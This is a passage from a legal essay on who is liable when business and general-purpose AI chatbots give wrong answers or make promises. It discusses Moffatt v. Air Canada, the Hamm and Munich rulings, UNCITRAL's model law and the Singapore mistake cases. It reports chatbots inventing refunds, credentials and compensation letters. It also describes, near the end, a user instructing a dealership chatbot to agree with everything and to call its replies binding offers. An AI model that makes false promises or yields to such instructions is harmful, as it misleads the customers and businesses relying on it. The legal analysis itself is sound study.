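Chinese consumer bodies and lawyers draw much the same distinction. The China Consumers Association told Qi that what a business's own chatbot writes is part of the service the business provides, while a third party's general-purpose AI usually doesn't represent the merchant. In People's Daily Overseas Edition's *AI客服“转人工”难？* (2026), the lawyer Liao Huaixue says customers' trust is reasonable when the company has put the chatbot at its official customer-service entry point, given it the access it needs to look up information or confirm orders, and not clearly warned customers about the risk.

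Businesses don't always accept this. The same article describes a platform whose chatbot promised a shopper a coupon within 24 hours. The coupon never came, and a human agent told the shopper that the AI's replies didn't count. On Liao's reasoning, that is a poor answer, because the platform issues coupons and used the chatbot to deal with customers.

A Chinese national standard on customer service, in force since September 2026, might complicate such disputes. According to People's Daily Overseas Edition, the standard allows AI to explain the rules on prices, refunds and compensation and to collect documents, but a person or a standardised process should give final confirmation. A shop could therefore argue that customers should wait for that confirmation, and a customer could reply that the shop ignored the standard by letting its chatbot give it. The standard is only a recommendation,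 but Legal Daily's *《顾客联络服务 人工与智能客户服务协同要求》实施 AI与人工客服流转规则有“标”可依* (2026) quotes Wu Yansong, who helped draft the standard and expects that courts could use it as evidence of normal industry practice.

### The same sentence from three assistants

The difference is easiest to see when different speakers say the same sentence, "If I'm wrong about this, you'll get 100,000 yuan."

**An insurer's claims chatbot.** A homeowner asks whether her policy covers storm damage to her roof. The chatbot says it does and adds the sentence. Insurers pay money when certain things happen, so the sentence is closely linked to the business. If her repairs will cost about 100,000 yuan, she could reasonably read the message as a decision on her claim. If they will cost 5,000, the message looks more like an offer of a bizarre bonus, and the insurer could argue that she must have known something had gone wrong.

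In England she would also need consideration, and the premium she paid last year wouldn't count as consideration for a new promise. Her case would be stronger if the chatbot had written the sentence before she bought the policy, or if she had agreed to drop a larger claim in return. She might not need a new promise if the policy already covers the roof.

A shop's chatbot tells a customer looking at a 3,000-yuan television that no other shop in the city sells it for less, and then adds the sentence. Price matching is normal in retail, but paying a customer more than thirty times the price is not. Li Peiran notes that a shop may not be fully responsible for an obvious error that the customer knew or should have known about.

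If the chatbot had promised to refund the difference, the customer would have a strong case. The promise would be close to the one in *Carlill*, and he gave something in return when he bought the television. A court might still have to work out which shops count and how long he has to find a lower price. How he got the promise would also matter. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a social media post about a customer who reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British shop's chatbot to raise a discount to 80%. That customer had much less reason to think the shop had decided to offer such a discount.

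With a general-purpose assistant like the one Liang used, the link between the assistant's words and the company is weak. Liang would probably have lost in England as well. A reasonable user probably wouldn't think that the company had decided, in the middle of an argument about a campus, to stake 100,000 yuan on the answer. Liang also gave nothing in exchange for the promise. The app hadn't asked him to do anything for the money, whereas Mrs Carlill had used the smoke ball as directed.

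The result could change if the company advertised an accuracy guarantee, told the model to offer compensation, or had paid other users after similar promises. A formal-looking document probably wouldn't be enough to change it. Caitongshe describes a Doubao user who cancelled a flight after the assistant told him the fee would be 5%. The fee was actually 40%, which cost him 600 yuan. Doubao promised to repay him if he hadn't recovered the money by 6 May and generated a "compensation commitment letter". According to Gu, when the date came, Doubao told him it was an AI and couldn't transfer money.

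He has sued, and unlike Liang he can point to an actual loss. The loss mainly helps his claim over the wrong answer about the fee, because he had already lost the 600 yuan when Doubao made its promise. The letter came from the same process as the rest of the chat, so it adds little evidence that ByteDance had agreed to pay. He might argue that the company has known about such promises at least since the Hangzhou case and has let its assistant keep making them. That is some evidence of carelessness, but it isn't quite an agreement to honour the promises.

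The shop owner's overnight report falls between these cases. People use general-purpose assistants for tasks like comparing suppliers, so the promise is more closely linked to the provider's business than an offer of cash is. If the assistant had also confirmed a scheduled task, the owner would have good reason to think that the company's service included a report at nine. But if he uses a free account, he has probably given nothing in return, and if he subscribes, he has paid for general access, not for this report. He would probably struggle to establish a contract for the report, and might do better to argue that the assistant misled him about what it could do.

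## Liability for a wrong answer that someone relied on

The shop owner who waited for an overnight report may have no contract, but he arranged a meeting because an assistant told him something untrue. Several legal claims are available for that kind of loss. Under negligent misrepresentation, a business can have to pay for a careless false statement. Under consumer-protection law, it can be ordered to stop misleading people, sometimes before anyone has lost money. In some countries, promissory estoppel can bind it to a promise even if it received nothing in return. Courts have considered all of these claims in chatbot cases, but only in a handful of known ones, and mostly over false statements rather than broken promises.

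### What a claimant must prove

The Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as a case of negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the five requirements from a 1993 judgment of the Supreme Court of Canada: a duty of care; an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement; negligence in making it; reasonable reliance on it; and a loss caused by that reliance.

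The duty of care limits this tort. A careless statement can reach many people, so courts don't impose a duty on everyone who gives out information. They usually look for a relationship in which the speaker could expect this particular listener to rely on the answer. That relationship is easy to find between an airline and a passenger whose question it answers, but much harder to find between the provider of a free general-purpose assistant and a user, who may ask about anything.

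The tort normally covers statements of fact, such as "I have approved your refund", not broken promises. But a promise can imply facts about the present. An assistant that offers to work overnight implies that it can. If it has no software for doing so, the implied statement was false from the start, and the shop owner can complain about that.

English law gives customers an easier claim when a business's false statement led them to enter a contract with it. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the business must pay damages unless it proves that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to. That might be hard to prove if an AI assistant wrote the statement and nobody at the business had read it.

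### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could apply for the reduced bereavement rate within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued.

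That was wrong. In the same reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to an Air Canada page that said the policy did not apply to requests made after travel was complete. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and learned from an employee that each flight would cost about $380 at the reduced rate (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars). There was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether a passenger could apply afterwards.

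Moffatt paid $794.98 for the outbound flight and, five days later, $845.38 for the return, then applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023, after a long email exchange, an Air Canada employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

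Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term "negligent misrepresentation". Rivers treated the complaint as a claim of that kind because it was essentially about relying on wrong advice. He decided the case on the documents, without a hearing, and readily found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was providing a service to a customer.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, though Air Canada may never have put it that way. He called the argument remarkable and rejected it, reasoning that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether on a static page or in a chat.

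The airline's better argument was that the linked page had the correct rule. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of the website against another. Air Canada could perhaps have emphasized that the link was in the chatbot's own reply, so Moffatt would not have had to search for it. But the reply already explained what to do, including the form and the deadline, and people mostly follow a link when they think something is missing.

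Rivers also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. This finding may be the hardest to apply to newer assistants. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, but the exchange took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have displayed a sentence that somebody had written. An employee could have caught the mistake by comparing that sentence with the policy. A language model writes a new answer each time, and can answer a question correctly in a hundred tests and wrongly for the next customer. An airline that had tested its assistant thoroughly and corrected every error it found would have a better argument that it had taken reasonable care.

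### The missing $20

Air Canada had to pay $812.02 in total, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages should have been $670.88. Rivers compared what Moffatt paid with what the two flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, including charges and tax. His own components give these figures:

| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Both flights |
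|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $794.98 | $845.38 | $1,640.36 |
| Bereavement fare | $380.00 | $380.00 | $760.00 |
| Fixed charges | $62.12 | $67.12 | $129.24 |
| Tax | $22.11 | $58.13 | $80.24 |
| Price at the bereavement fare | $464.23 | $505.25 | $969.48 |
| Difference | $330.75 | $340.13 | $670.88 |

Rivers wrote $474.23 instead of $464.23 for the outbound flight at the reduced fare, and $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36 for the total that Moffatt had paid. Each error cost Moffatt $10. Moffatt had correctly subtracted two $380 fares from the price paid and got $880.36, but because of the wrong total, Rivers changed this to $870.36. With the right damages and slightly more interest, the order would have come to about $833.

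### Why the award looks like a kept promise

The $670.88 is also what Moffatt would have received if Air Canada had honoured the chatbot's answer. That is a little surprising, because tort damages are supposed to undo the effects of a false statement, not give the claimant what it promised.

The explanation depends on what Moffatt would otherwise have done. If the chatbot had given the real rule, Moffatt could presumably have asked for the reduced fare before flying and paid $969.48. The loss from the wrong answer would then equal the refund. If Moffatt would have bought the same tickets at the same price anyway, the wrong answer caused no loss.

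Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice at the full fare. Moffatt would then have kept the whole $1,640.36 but would not have had the flights, so the damages have to be reduced by what the flights were worth. The usual measure is the price paid minus the market value at the time of the sale. Rivers treated $380 as the market value of each flight before charges and tax, so the damages equal the refund.

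Air Canada could have argued that the market value of a last-minute seat is what other passengers pay for it, which would have reduced the damages to little or nothing. But the airline supplied no figures, and Rivers assumed that it would have produced evidence of a different bereavement fare if it had any.

Moffatt might have recovered the same amount more directly through a contract claim. Moffatt bought the tickets after the chatbot had described the refund, so the price could have been consideration for the refund. Moffatt also applied the day before the return flight, so the request for that ticket arguably complied even with the policy on the airline's own page. Rivers did not discuss either point.

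In other cases, the two measures can differ. Suppose that before paying $420 for her ticket, the passenger in the refund example had asked the chatbot whether the airline would refund her if she was hospitalized, and it had wrongly answered yes. If it had answered no, she would have bought insurance for $40 that covered the fare. Keeping the promise would now cost the airline $420, but her loss in tort is $380, because she saved the $40 premium. If she would have travelled uninsured anyway, she has no claim in tort.

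The gap is much larger when a chatbot promises something very generous. Hinojosa recounts that the British shop's chatbot issued a code for 80% off, which the shop's system rejected. The customer then paid a deposit on a large order and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. The customer lost the discount, but once the deposit was returned, there was little left for tort law to compensate.

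Many of these losses are also too small to be worth a lawsuit. In a Swiss case reported in Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026), a father asked the chatbot of the mobile operator GoMo about roaming charges before his daughter went to France. It told him her plan included up to three gigabytes of data. She used much less and still got a bill for 44 francs. GoMo would cancel the bill only if she moved to a plan that cost five francs more. It paid the money back after a consumer programme on Swiss radio and television took up the case. GoMo's parent company explained that the chatbot had mixed up two pieces of information.

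Lawyers cite *Moffatt* so often partly because disputes like it rarely produce a judgment. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, small-claims courts are unlikely to set the rules on companies' liability for AI. Air Canada's weak defence also contributed a good deal to the decision. For instance, the airline relied on contract terms that it never submitted, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether they protected it.

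### Misleading commercial practice

Consumer-protection law can reach a business even if nobody has lost money. In Germany, a recognised consumer association can ask a court to stop misleading conduct under the Act against Unfair Competition, which reflects an EU directive. The association must show:

- a commercial act by the business, meaning conduct connected with selling something or with making or carrying out a contract
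- false or deceptive information, for example about the qualifications of the people who provide a service
- a likely effect on consumers, who might make a decision that they would not otherwise have made
- a risk that the business will do it again, which German courts presume after the first breach.

There is no need to prove negligence, or that any particular customer believed the information.

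The Higher Regional Court of Hamm applied these rules to a chatbot on 12 May 2026. The defendant, Aesthetify GmbH, sells laser, Botox and similar beauty treatments, according to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*. Its two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". Neither has completed the further training required in Germany to use the title *Facharzt* (specialist).

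On 3 April 2025, a visitor to the company's website asked its chatbot whether the two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It replied that they were. When the visitor asked which specialist title they held, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine. When the visitor asked whether they were specialists at all, it called them specialists in aesthetic treatments. Neither doctor was a specialist in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the other two titles don't exist. Each answer ended by asking whether the visitor would like an appointment.

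A consumer association sent Aesthetify a warning letter a week later. The company switched the chatbot off and then had it changed. A new instruction in the prompt required neutral answers to any question that contained the word *Facharzt*, and a filter suppressed the word in the chatbot's replies. Aesthetify admitted that the answers had been wrong and called them a regrettable technical oversight. But it refused to pay €260 for the letter or to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if it happened again, so the association sued.

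### Who controlled the chatbot

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's answers were not the company's own conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities and no person had decided on any particular answer. It also argued that a software firm had built the chatbot using only the company's web pages and FAQs, which did not call the directors specialists.

The judges were willing to assume that nobody controlled the chatbot's individual answers. They still held Aesthetify responsible, because it had chosen to run the chatbot and could limit how it replied. They compared the chatbot with a program that generated contracts from customers' entries. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had treated the business behind that program as acting through it. The judges recognised that the contract program assembled passages written by people and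 that the chatbot might not, but both handled each request without human involvement. Aesthetify was also responsible for the software firm it had hired.

The judges' main evidence of control was that Aesthetify could stop the false answers after the complaint with an instruction and a filter. They reasoned that it therefore had decisive influence over how the chatbot communicated with customers. This seems persuasive for the question about specialists, but it is partly hindsight. A filter for one word shows that a business can prevent an error it knows about, and is weaker evidence that it could have prevented one nobody had thought of.

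A business might also worry that fixing its chatbot will create evidence against it. In US federal courts, a claimant can't use a later repair to prove negligence, but can use it to prove that the defendant had control, if the defendant disputes that. Aesthetify disputed control, so its changes would probably have been admissible there too.

The Hamm judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even if the association had needed to show a lack of care. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether their doctor is a specialist. Healthcare businesses have to meet strict standards, and the fix was easy, so the company should have prevented these answers before it launched the chatbot. That reasoning gives deployers a fairly practical test, which is to check the answers to the questions customers are most likely to ask. It wouldn't obviously cover a question that nobody could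 have predicted, and the judges left open what happens when a user provokes the wrong answer.

Aesthetify finally argued that users know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles, which were accurate. The court found no basis for assuming this. It believed that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they think machines make fewer mistakes. The judges added that a company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. They cited no surveys to support their view of what people believe, so a later court with better evidence might disagree.

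The court ordered Aesthetify to stop using the three titles for its directors and to pay the €260, with a fine of up to €250,000 for any future breach. The judgment is against the company, although DLA Piper describes the court as holding the two doctors responsible. The directors personally risk only detention, and only if the company breaks the order.

No patient received any money, because the association had asked only for an order to stop and for its costs. Since 2022, German law has also let individual consumers claim damages when a business intentionally or negligently misleads them into a decision. A patient who booked a treatment because of the chatbot's answer could try that claim, but would have to prove the loss.

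The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The Hamm court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. There was no sign of a ruling from that court by early December, and it is unclear whether Aesthetify has appealed. Hamm is a higher regional court, but it heard this case at first instance because consumer associations bring such claims there directly. So no other court has yet reviewed its findings about the chatbot.

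### Google's AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026, two weeks after the Hamm judgment, a regional court in Munich decided a case about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results (LG München I, 2026). Two related publishing companies complained about the overview that appeared when someone searched for the name of their online shop together with the German word for "scam". The overview began with "yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It also connected the publishers with firms they had nothing to do with, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection.

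German courts normally require a search engine to act only after someone has told it about an obvious violation on a page it links to. The Munich judges refused to apply this rule to the overviews. They held that the statements were Google's own, because its software had evaluated other people's pages and written something new, and only Google could influence the algorithms. Courts give search engines special protection because the internet would be unusable without them, but the judges said Google could not rely on that protection here because people can search the internet without the overviews.

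Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it, at least when readers can understand the headline on its own. In the Munich, Hamm and Canadian cases, a correct source was available, or at least a way to discover the error, but neither the two courts nor the Canadian tribunal made the reader responsible for checking.

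The publishers sued because the overviews damaged their reputation, not because they had relied on an answer. The ruling therefore bears more on who is responsible for generated text than on who must compensate a misled customer. It is also an interim injunction, a temporary court order based on limited evidence, and Google planned to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

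Other German courts have ruled similarly. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists a Frankfurt ruling from September 2025 that accepted such liability in principle under competition law, and a Hamburg ruling from the same month about a chatbot's invented statement. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reports the most recent ruling, in which a court in Aachen temporarily banned false claims about a senior doctor in Google's AI Mode.

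Vetrugno thinks these rulings converge and that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system writes. That is plausible for court orders to stop a false statement, but less certain for claims for money. The Munich court stressed that Google's liability did not depend on fault, whereas in the Hangzhou case Liang sought compensation and lost partly because the provider had taken reasonable care. A German court could order a company to stop making a false statement and still refuse damages to someone who relied on it.

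### California's ban on blaming the AI

Aesthetify's autonomy defence would fail in California, where the Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the claimant's harm. The rule has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

The three verbs cover nearly everyone behind a chatbot. In the refund case, the developer built the model, the vendor probably modified it, and the airline used it. A consumer can also "use" AI, so the rule might stop the laptop buyer from blaming her shopping agent if its purchase harmed the seller.

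But the statute only removes a defence. The passenger still has to prove every element of her claim, and the airline can still argue that it did not cause her loss, that it could not have foreseen the loss, or that somebody else was at fault, such as the vendor for writing poor instructions.

An airline can't argue that its chatbot acted on its own, but it might still argue that nobody could have foreseen the chatbot inventing a $420 refund. That argument would be hard to win now, because language models are well known to make things up. It would be stronger if the chatbot had passed careful tests and then produced something bizarre. The statute also may not matter much for contract claims, because foreseeability and comparative fault, which the legislature preserved, are mainly tort concepts.

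### Promissory estoppel

In none of these rulings did a court hold a business to a promise about the future. Moffatt won because of a wrong description of an existing policy, and the German cases were about qualifications and reputations. For a pure promise that the customer gave nothing for, the closest thing to a contract claim is promissory estoppel. In most US states, a claimant has to show that:

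- the business made a clear and definite promise
- it should reasonably have expected the promise to make someone act, or hold back from acting
- the claimant did so, and it was reasonable
- a court can avoid injustice only by enforcing the promise, at least in part.

In *Smith v. Substack*, a US court rejected a claim based on a chatbot's answers because they were not definite enough, the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2024) reported. Smith had asked the chatbot of Substack, an online publishing platform, whether the company responds to emails, and then whether it would certainly do so. Both times the chatbot answered, "Yes, Substack responds to emails." Smith said the company never replied to his inquiries, even when he asked why it was ignoring him.

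The court understandably objected that the chatbot's answers were vague, since they described a general practice and did not specify when Substack would reply or what about. The refund message is far more definite, because it specifies an amount, a card and a deadline. The court's objection would not apply to it, so the ruling doesn't prevent a passenger from winning on better facts.

She would also need to have acted on the message, for example by letting the deadline pass on her $300 insurance claim. US courts can enforce the whole promise or award less, so she might get $420 or only the $300 she gave up.

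The rule would help her less in England, where courts generally allow promissory estoppel only as a defence. Suppose the airline's chatbot tells her that she need not pay a $50 fee for changing her flight, she relies on this, and the airline later demands the money. She could use the chatbot's promise to resist the demand, but she could not sue for a $420 refund on that basis alone. Australian courts do allow claims of this kind.

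For the shop owner, promissory estoppel might fit better than misrepresentation, at least in the United States. A promise to compare twelve suppliers by nine o'clock is definite enough, and people usually ask for a report by a certain time because they plan to use it then. If he paid $150 for a meeting room, a court could award him that amount without deciding what the report was worth. The provider would reply that the promise was never its own, an argument that succeeded in Hangzhou, and that the owner could have checked whether the assistant had scheduled anything. He would have a good answer if the assistant had confirmed a scheduled task. Without that confirmation, the court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to book a room because of one sentence in a chat.

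## Promises the business never expected

A business may accept that its assistant's message was the business's own act and looked like an offer, but still object that it never expected the assistant to write such a message. Whether this objection succeeds depends at least as much on what the customer knew as on how surprised the business was.

### Surprises, typing errors and regrets

An unexpected output is a message or other action that the business using the system could not reasonably have foreseen. Someone may have programmed the software wrongly or tampered with it. It may also have worked as designed, which is common with language models. While UNCITRAL was preparing its Model Law on Automated Contracting, participants described an unexpected action as one that would have led the business to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms if it had known about the action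 from the outset.

A person's typing error is a separate matter. Section 10 of UETA, as enacted in the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, lets some buyers cancel an order they mistyped at an automated checkout. A buyer normally loses this right if the shop shows a confirmation screen, because UETA's drafters thought the screen gives enough opportunity to correct the error.

The rule doesn't help a shop whose own chatbot gets a price wrong. The general law of mistake mostly governs that case. The exception is when the shop and the customer have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors. If the shop followed the procedure and the customer didn't, the shop can escape an error that the customer would have caught by following it.

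Regretting a promise also doesn't excuse a business. Suppose a shop allows its bot to offer discounts of up to 25% and finds at the end of the month that the bot gave every customer 25%. The shop may have lost money, but the bot did what the shop had allowed. Under the Model Law, a court judges what the business could have expected at the time of the action, so bad sales figures a month later make no difference.

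The answer is less clear if an employee enters 50% in the bot's settings instead of 5% by mistake. UNCITRAL includes programming errors among the possible causes of an unexpected action. But a customer could argue that the shop only had to read its own settings to know what the bot would do.

### UNCITRAL's two conditions

Article 8 of the Model Law deals with unexpected actions. It is optional, because some of those who worked on the text thought existing law was good enough and worried that a special rule would interfere with it. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system produces. Article 8 makes an exception. The other side may not rely on the system's action if, in light of all the circumstances:

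- the business could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the business did not expect it.

Both conditions must hold, and the airline would probably fail both in the refund case. Passengers often ask support chatbots about refunds, so the airline could have expected a wrong answer on that subject. Even if this promise surprised the airline, the passenger had no reason to know that.

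To decide what a business could have expected, a court would consider factors such as the purpose of the contract, the type of transaction and the usual practice between the parties. Information about how the system works may also be relevant, although UNCITRAL accepts that a business may not easily understand it.

It makes more sense to ask whether a business expected the particular action than whether it knew that language models make things up. A customer might argue that a business with that knowledge must expect anything, but this seems to go too far. UNCITRAL wrote article 8 mainly for systems whose output is unpredictable, and the article would be nearly useless if unpredictability alone were enough to rule it out. A shop that knows its bot sometimes gets the delivery charge wrong does not therefore expect it to sell a $900 sofa for $9. But if the bot had already done so last week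 and the shop had left it running, the shop could hardly claim that it didn't expect another such sale.

When both conditions hold, the customer can't use the message to prove a contract or any particular term in it. But if a court struck out only a promised discount, the customer might owe the full price, which she never agreed to pay. It would be fairer to treat the whole sale as never made, but UNCITRAL doesn't explain how a court should choose.

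The parties can agree to a different rule. Article 8 also leaves the existing law of mistake in place, so a business that fails under the article may still succeed under that law. UNCITRAL does not specify who has to prove what.

### Printers for $66

A unilateral mistake is an error by one party about a contract's terms. Normally it has no legal effect, because courts hold people to what they appeared to agree to. The main exception is a mistake the other party knew about.

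In *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied this exception to an automated shop. Digilandmall sold a Hewlett Packard colour laser printer online for S$3,854 before tax. On 8 January 2003, an employee of a related company accidentally changed the price to S$66 while working on a training template. Nobody at Digilandmall noticed until the morning of 13 January, when a prospective customer asked whether the price was right. By then 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers, and the website had automatically confirmed their orders.

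Six of the buyers sued to get their printers. They had ordered 1,606 between them, according to *Unilateral Mistake at Common Law and in Equity*, a law journal note on the case. Most of them were friends who had told one another about the price in the middle of the night. One had chatted online with a friend who thought the price was a mistake, ordered 100 printers, and then emailed 54 people saying he did not know whether it was an error. Another ordered 760 after finding that the printer normally sold for about US$2,000.

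The judges held that a contract is void, meaning it never existed, if one party actually knew the other had made a mistake about a fundamental term such as the price. A buyer who deliberately shuts his eyes to the obvious counts as knowing. The court can infer knowledge from circumstances such as how many items the buyer ordered, how quickly he acted and what he had looked up.

If the buyer merely ought to have known of the mistake, the contract is valid unless a court sets it aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules that developed alongside the common law. The Singapore Court of Appeal also required some impropriety for this, such as the buyer suspecting a mistake and deliberately keeping quiet. The difference can affect people who later buy the goods. They acquire no rights under a void contract, but a court applying equity can protect them if they are innocent.

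All six buyers lost, even though the company had been careless. The judges had slight doubts about one buyer, who had seen the same price on Digilandmall's second website and phoned the company later that day to confirm his orders. But he had clearly suspected a mistake, and they thought he should have waited until morning to check before ordering.

Other countries have different rules. In the United States, a mistaken party can often escape the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, unless the mistaken party bore the risk of it. English courts seem not to accept Singapore's additional rule in equity.

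### Trades at 250 times the market rate

In the printer case, people decided to place the orders, so the judges could examine what those people knew. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered contracts in which programs had made the decisions on both sides.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform. B2C2 traded there using a program written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The program normally based its prices on other orders on the platform, but Boonen had given it a fallback price in case there were too few. That price was 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

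Quoine's trading program supplied most of the orders on the platform. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which stopped placing new orders. Six days later, so few orders remained that the platform's software wrongly calculated that two traders could not cover their loans. The software then bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

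Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void or voidable because the two traders had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew it.

Four of the five judges rejected this argument. Both programs were deterministic, so they always produced the same output from the same input. Such a program does only what its programmer told it to do, so the majority looked at what Boonen knew. They asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They also considered anything he learned before the trades, because a person who discovers a mistake and deliberately leaves the program running should not benefit from the mistake.

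Boonen had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program working and to protect B2C2 if something unusual happened. He thought such a trade was unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. So B2C2 did not have the necessary knowledge.

The majority also reasoned that the programs had worked as intended and that the two traders' real mistake was to assume that the platform would not fail. That mistake concerned the circumstances of the trades, not their terms.

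Legal commentators had already criticised the trial judge for looking at the programmer's knowledge. Low and Mik, quoted in the judgment, thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to know about a future mistake. They also objected that a party who learns of a contract only after it is made cannot have known of any mistake in it when it was made, and so might always escape the rule. The majority replied that a programmer only has to foresee the type of mistake, not the exact events. That answers the objection where a programmer sets out to exploit errors, but it does little to address cases where the programmer never thinks about them.

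The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term that would void the contract at common law, but he thought equity should help, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". His test was whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. Boonen had seen this himself, and emailed Quoine the morning after the trades about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep such a windfall when it could return the money without harm to itself or anyone else.

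The majority thought the email was irrelevant because Boonen wrote it after the trades. They also reasoned that the traders had chosen a system in which nobody would review a deal before it became binding. Mance's test seems to give the fairer result on these facts, but the majority's gives traders more certainty that a completed trade will stand.

### Whose knowledge counts when nobody wrote the reply

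When a person buys from a shop's chatbot, what the customer knew matters, and a court can investigate that much as the judges did in the printer case. Investigating this is harder when the customer also uses an AI system. Suppose a shop's chatbot mistakenly offers a $900 sofa for $9, and a man's AI shopping agent accepts while he is asleep. He doesn't know about the price, and no programmer decided how the agent would respond to it.

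The people most like Boonen are the engineers who trained the model, but they never thought about sofas. If only their knowledge counted, the man could keep almost any windfall. The Singapore Court of Appeal was reasoning about deterministic programs, so it did not commit itself to that result. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

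A court could instead look at what the man himself knew and what he told the agent to do. If he had instructed it to find pricing errors and buy before shops could correct them, he would be much like a programmer who designs software to exploit mistakes. UNCITRAL considered a similar rule, which would have treated a system's design and the circumstances of its use as evidence of a person's state of mind. It omitted the rule from the Model Law because legal requirements vary so much, and left the question to judges. The approach works well against a buyer who sets out to exploit errors, but it doesn't help the shop if the man only asked for a sofa under $500.

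The agent's records might show that the model noted that $9 was probably a mistake. The law often treats what a human agent knows as known to the principal. One of the printer buyers had asked his brother to order for him, and the court held that the brother's knowledge counted against the buyer. But software is not legally an agent, and researchers disagree about how to establish what a model "knows". It would also be odd for the man's right to the sofa to depend on whether the model happened to write down that the price looked wrong.

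Mance's reasonable trader avoids these problems because the test doesn't depend on anyone's actual thoughts. Article 8's test similarly depends on what the other side could reasonably be expected to have known. UNCITRAL explains that this means what a reasonable person in the same situation would have known, but the man could be treated as someone who was asleep or as someone who had seen the offer his agent saw. The second reading seems better, since otherwise people could improve their legal position by not looking at offers.

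It also matters what the shop was mistaken about. The shop could compare itself to Digilandmall, since it wanted $900 and its bot quoted $9. The buyer could compare the shop to the traders in *Quoine*, who wrongly assumed that a computer system would work properly. The comparison with Digilandmall is stronger, at least if the shop had given the bot the correct price. The majority in *Quoine* relied on the programs having done what they were meant to do, which is hard to say of a bot that ignores its price list. Article 8 makes this distinction less important because it covers unexpected actions whether or not the mistake was about a term.

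### The one-dollar car

In December 2023, Chris Bakke tried out the chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California. He told it to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer, "no takesies backsies". He then asked to buy a new Tahoe, an SUV that costs more than $50,000, for $1. The chatbot agreed and added the words he had given it. The dealership took the chatbot offline, and no court ruled on the exchange.

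Bakke would have trouble establishing a contract because no reasonable person in his position would have thought the dealership meant to sell him a car for a dollar. The phrase "legally binding" doesn't help him, since he dictated it. Even if the exchange looked like a contract, he plainly knew that the dealership had not intended the price. The low price alone would not prevent a contract, because common-law courts don't normally ask whether a price is fair.

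Article 8 would probably give the same answer. Bakke might argue that a business should expect people to play tricks on its chatbot, and this argument has become stronger since his trick became famous. But even if this argument succeeded, the dealership could still rely on the law of mistake.

Most customers who influence a chatbot's answer are much less blatant. The Hamm court left open what happens when a user provokes the wrong answer with a slanted question. It found that the questions about the two doctors were not slanted, although one was whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. So a question can apparently suggest the wrong answer without counting as slanted.

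A worried passenger might naturally write, "I was in hospital, so I'll get my money back, won't I?", and a slanted question like this may make a language model more likely to agree. If slanted questions always excused the business, many honest customers would lose their protection. It would be better to ask whether the customer had reason to know that the answer came from the pressure of the question rather than from the business's actual position.

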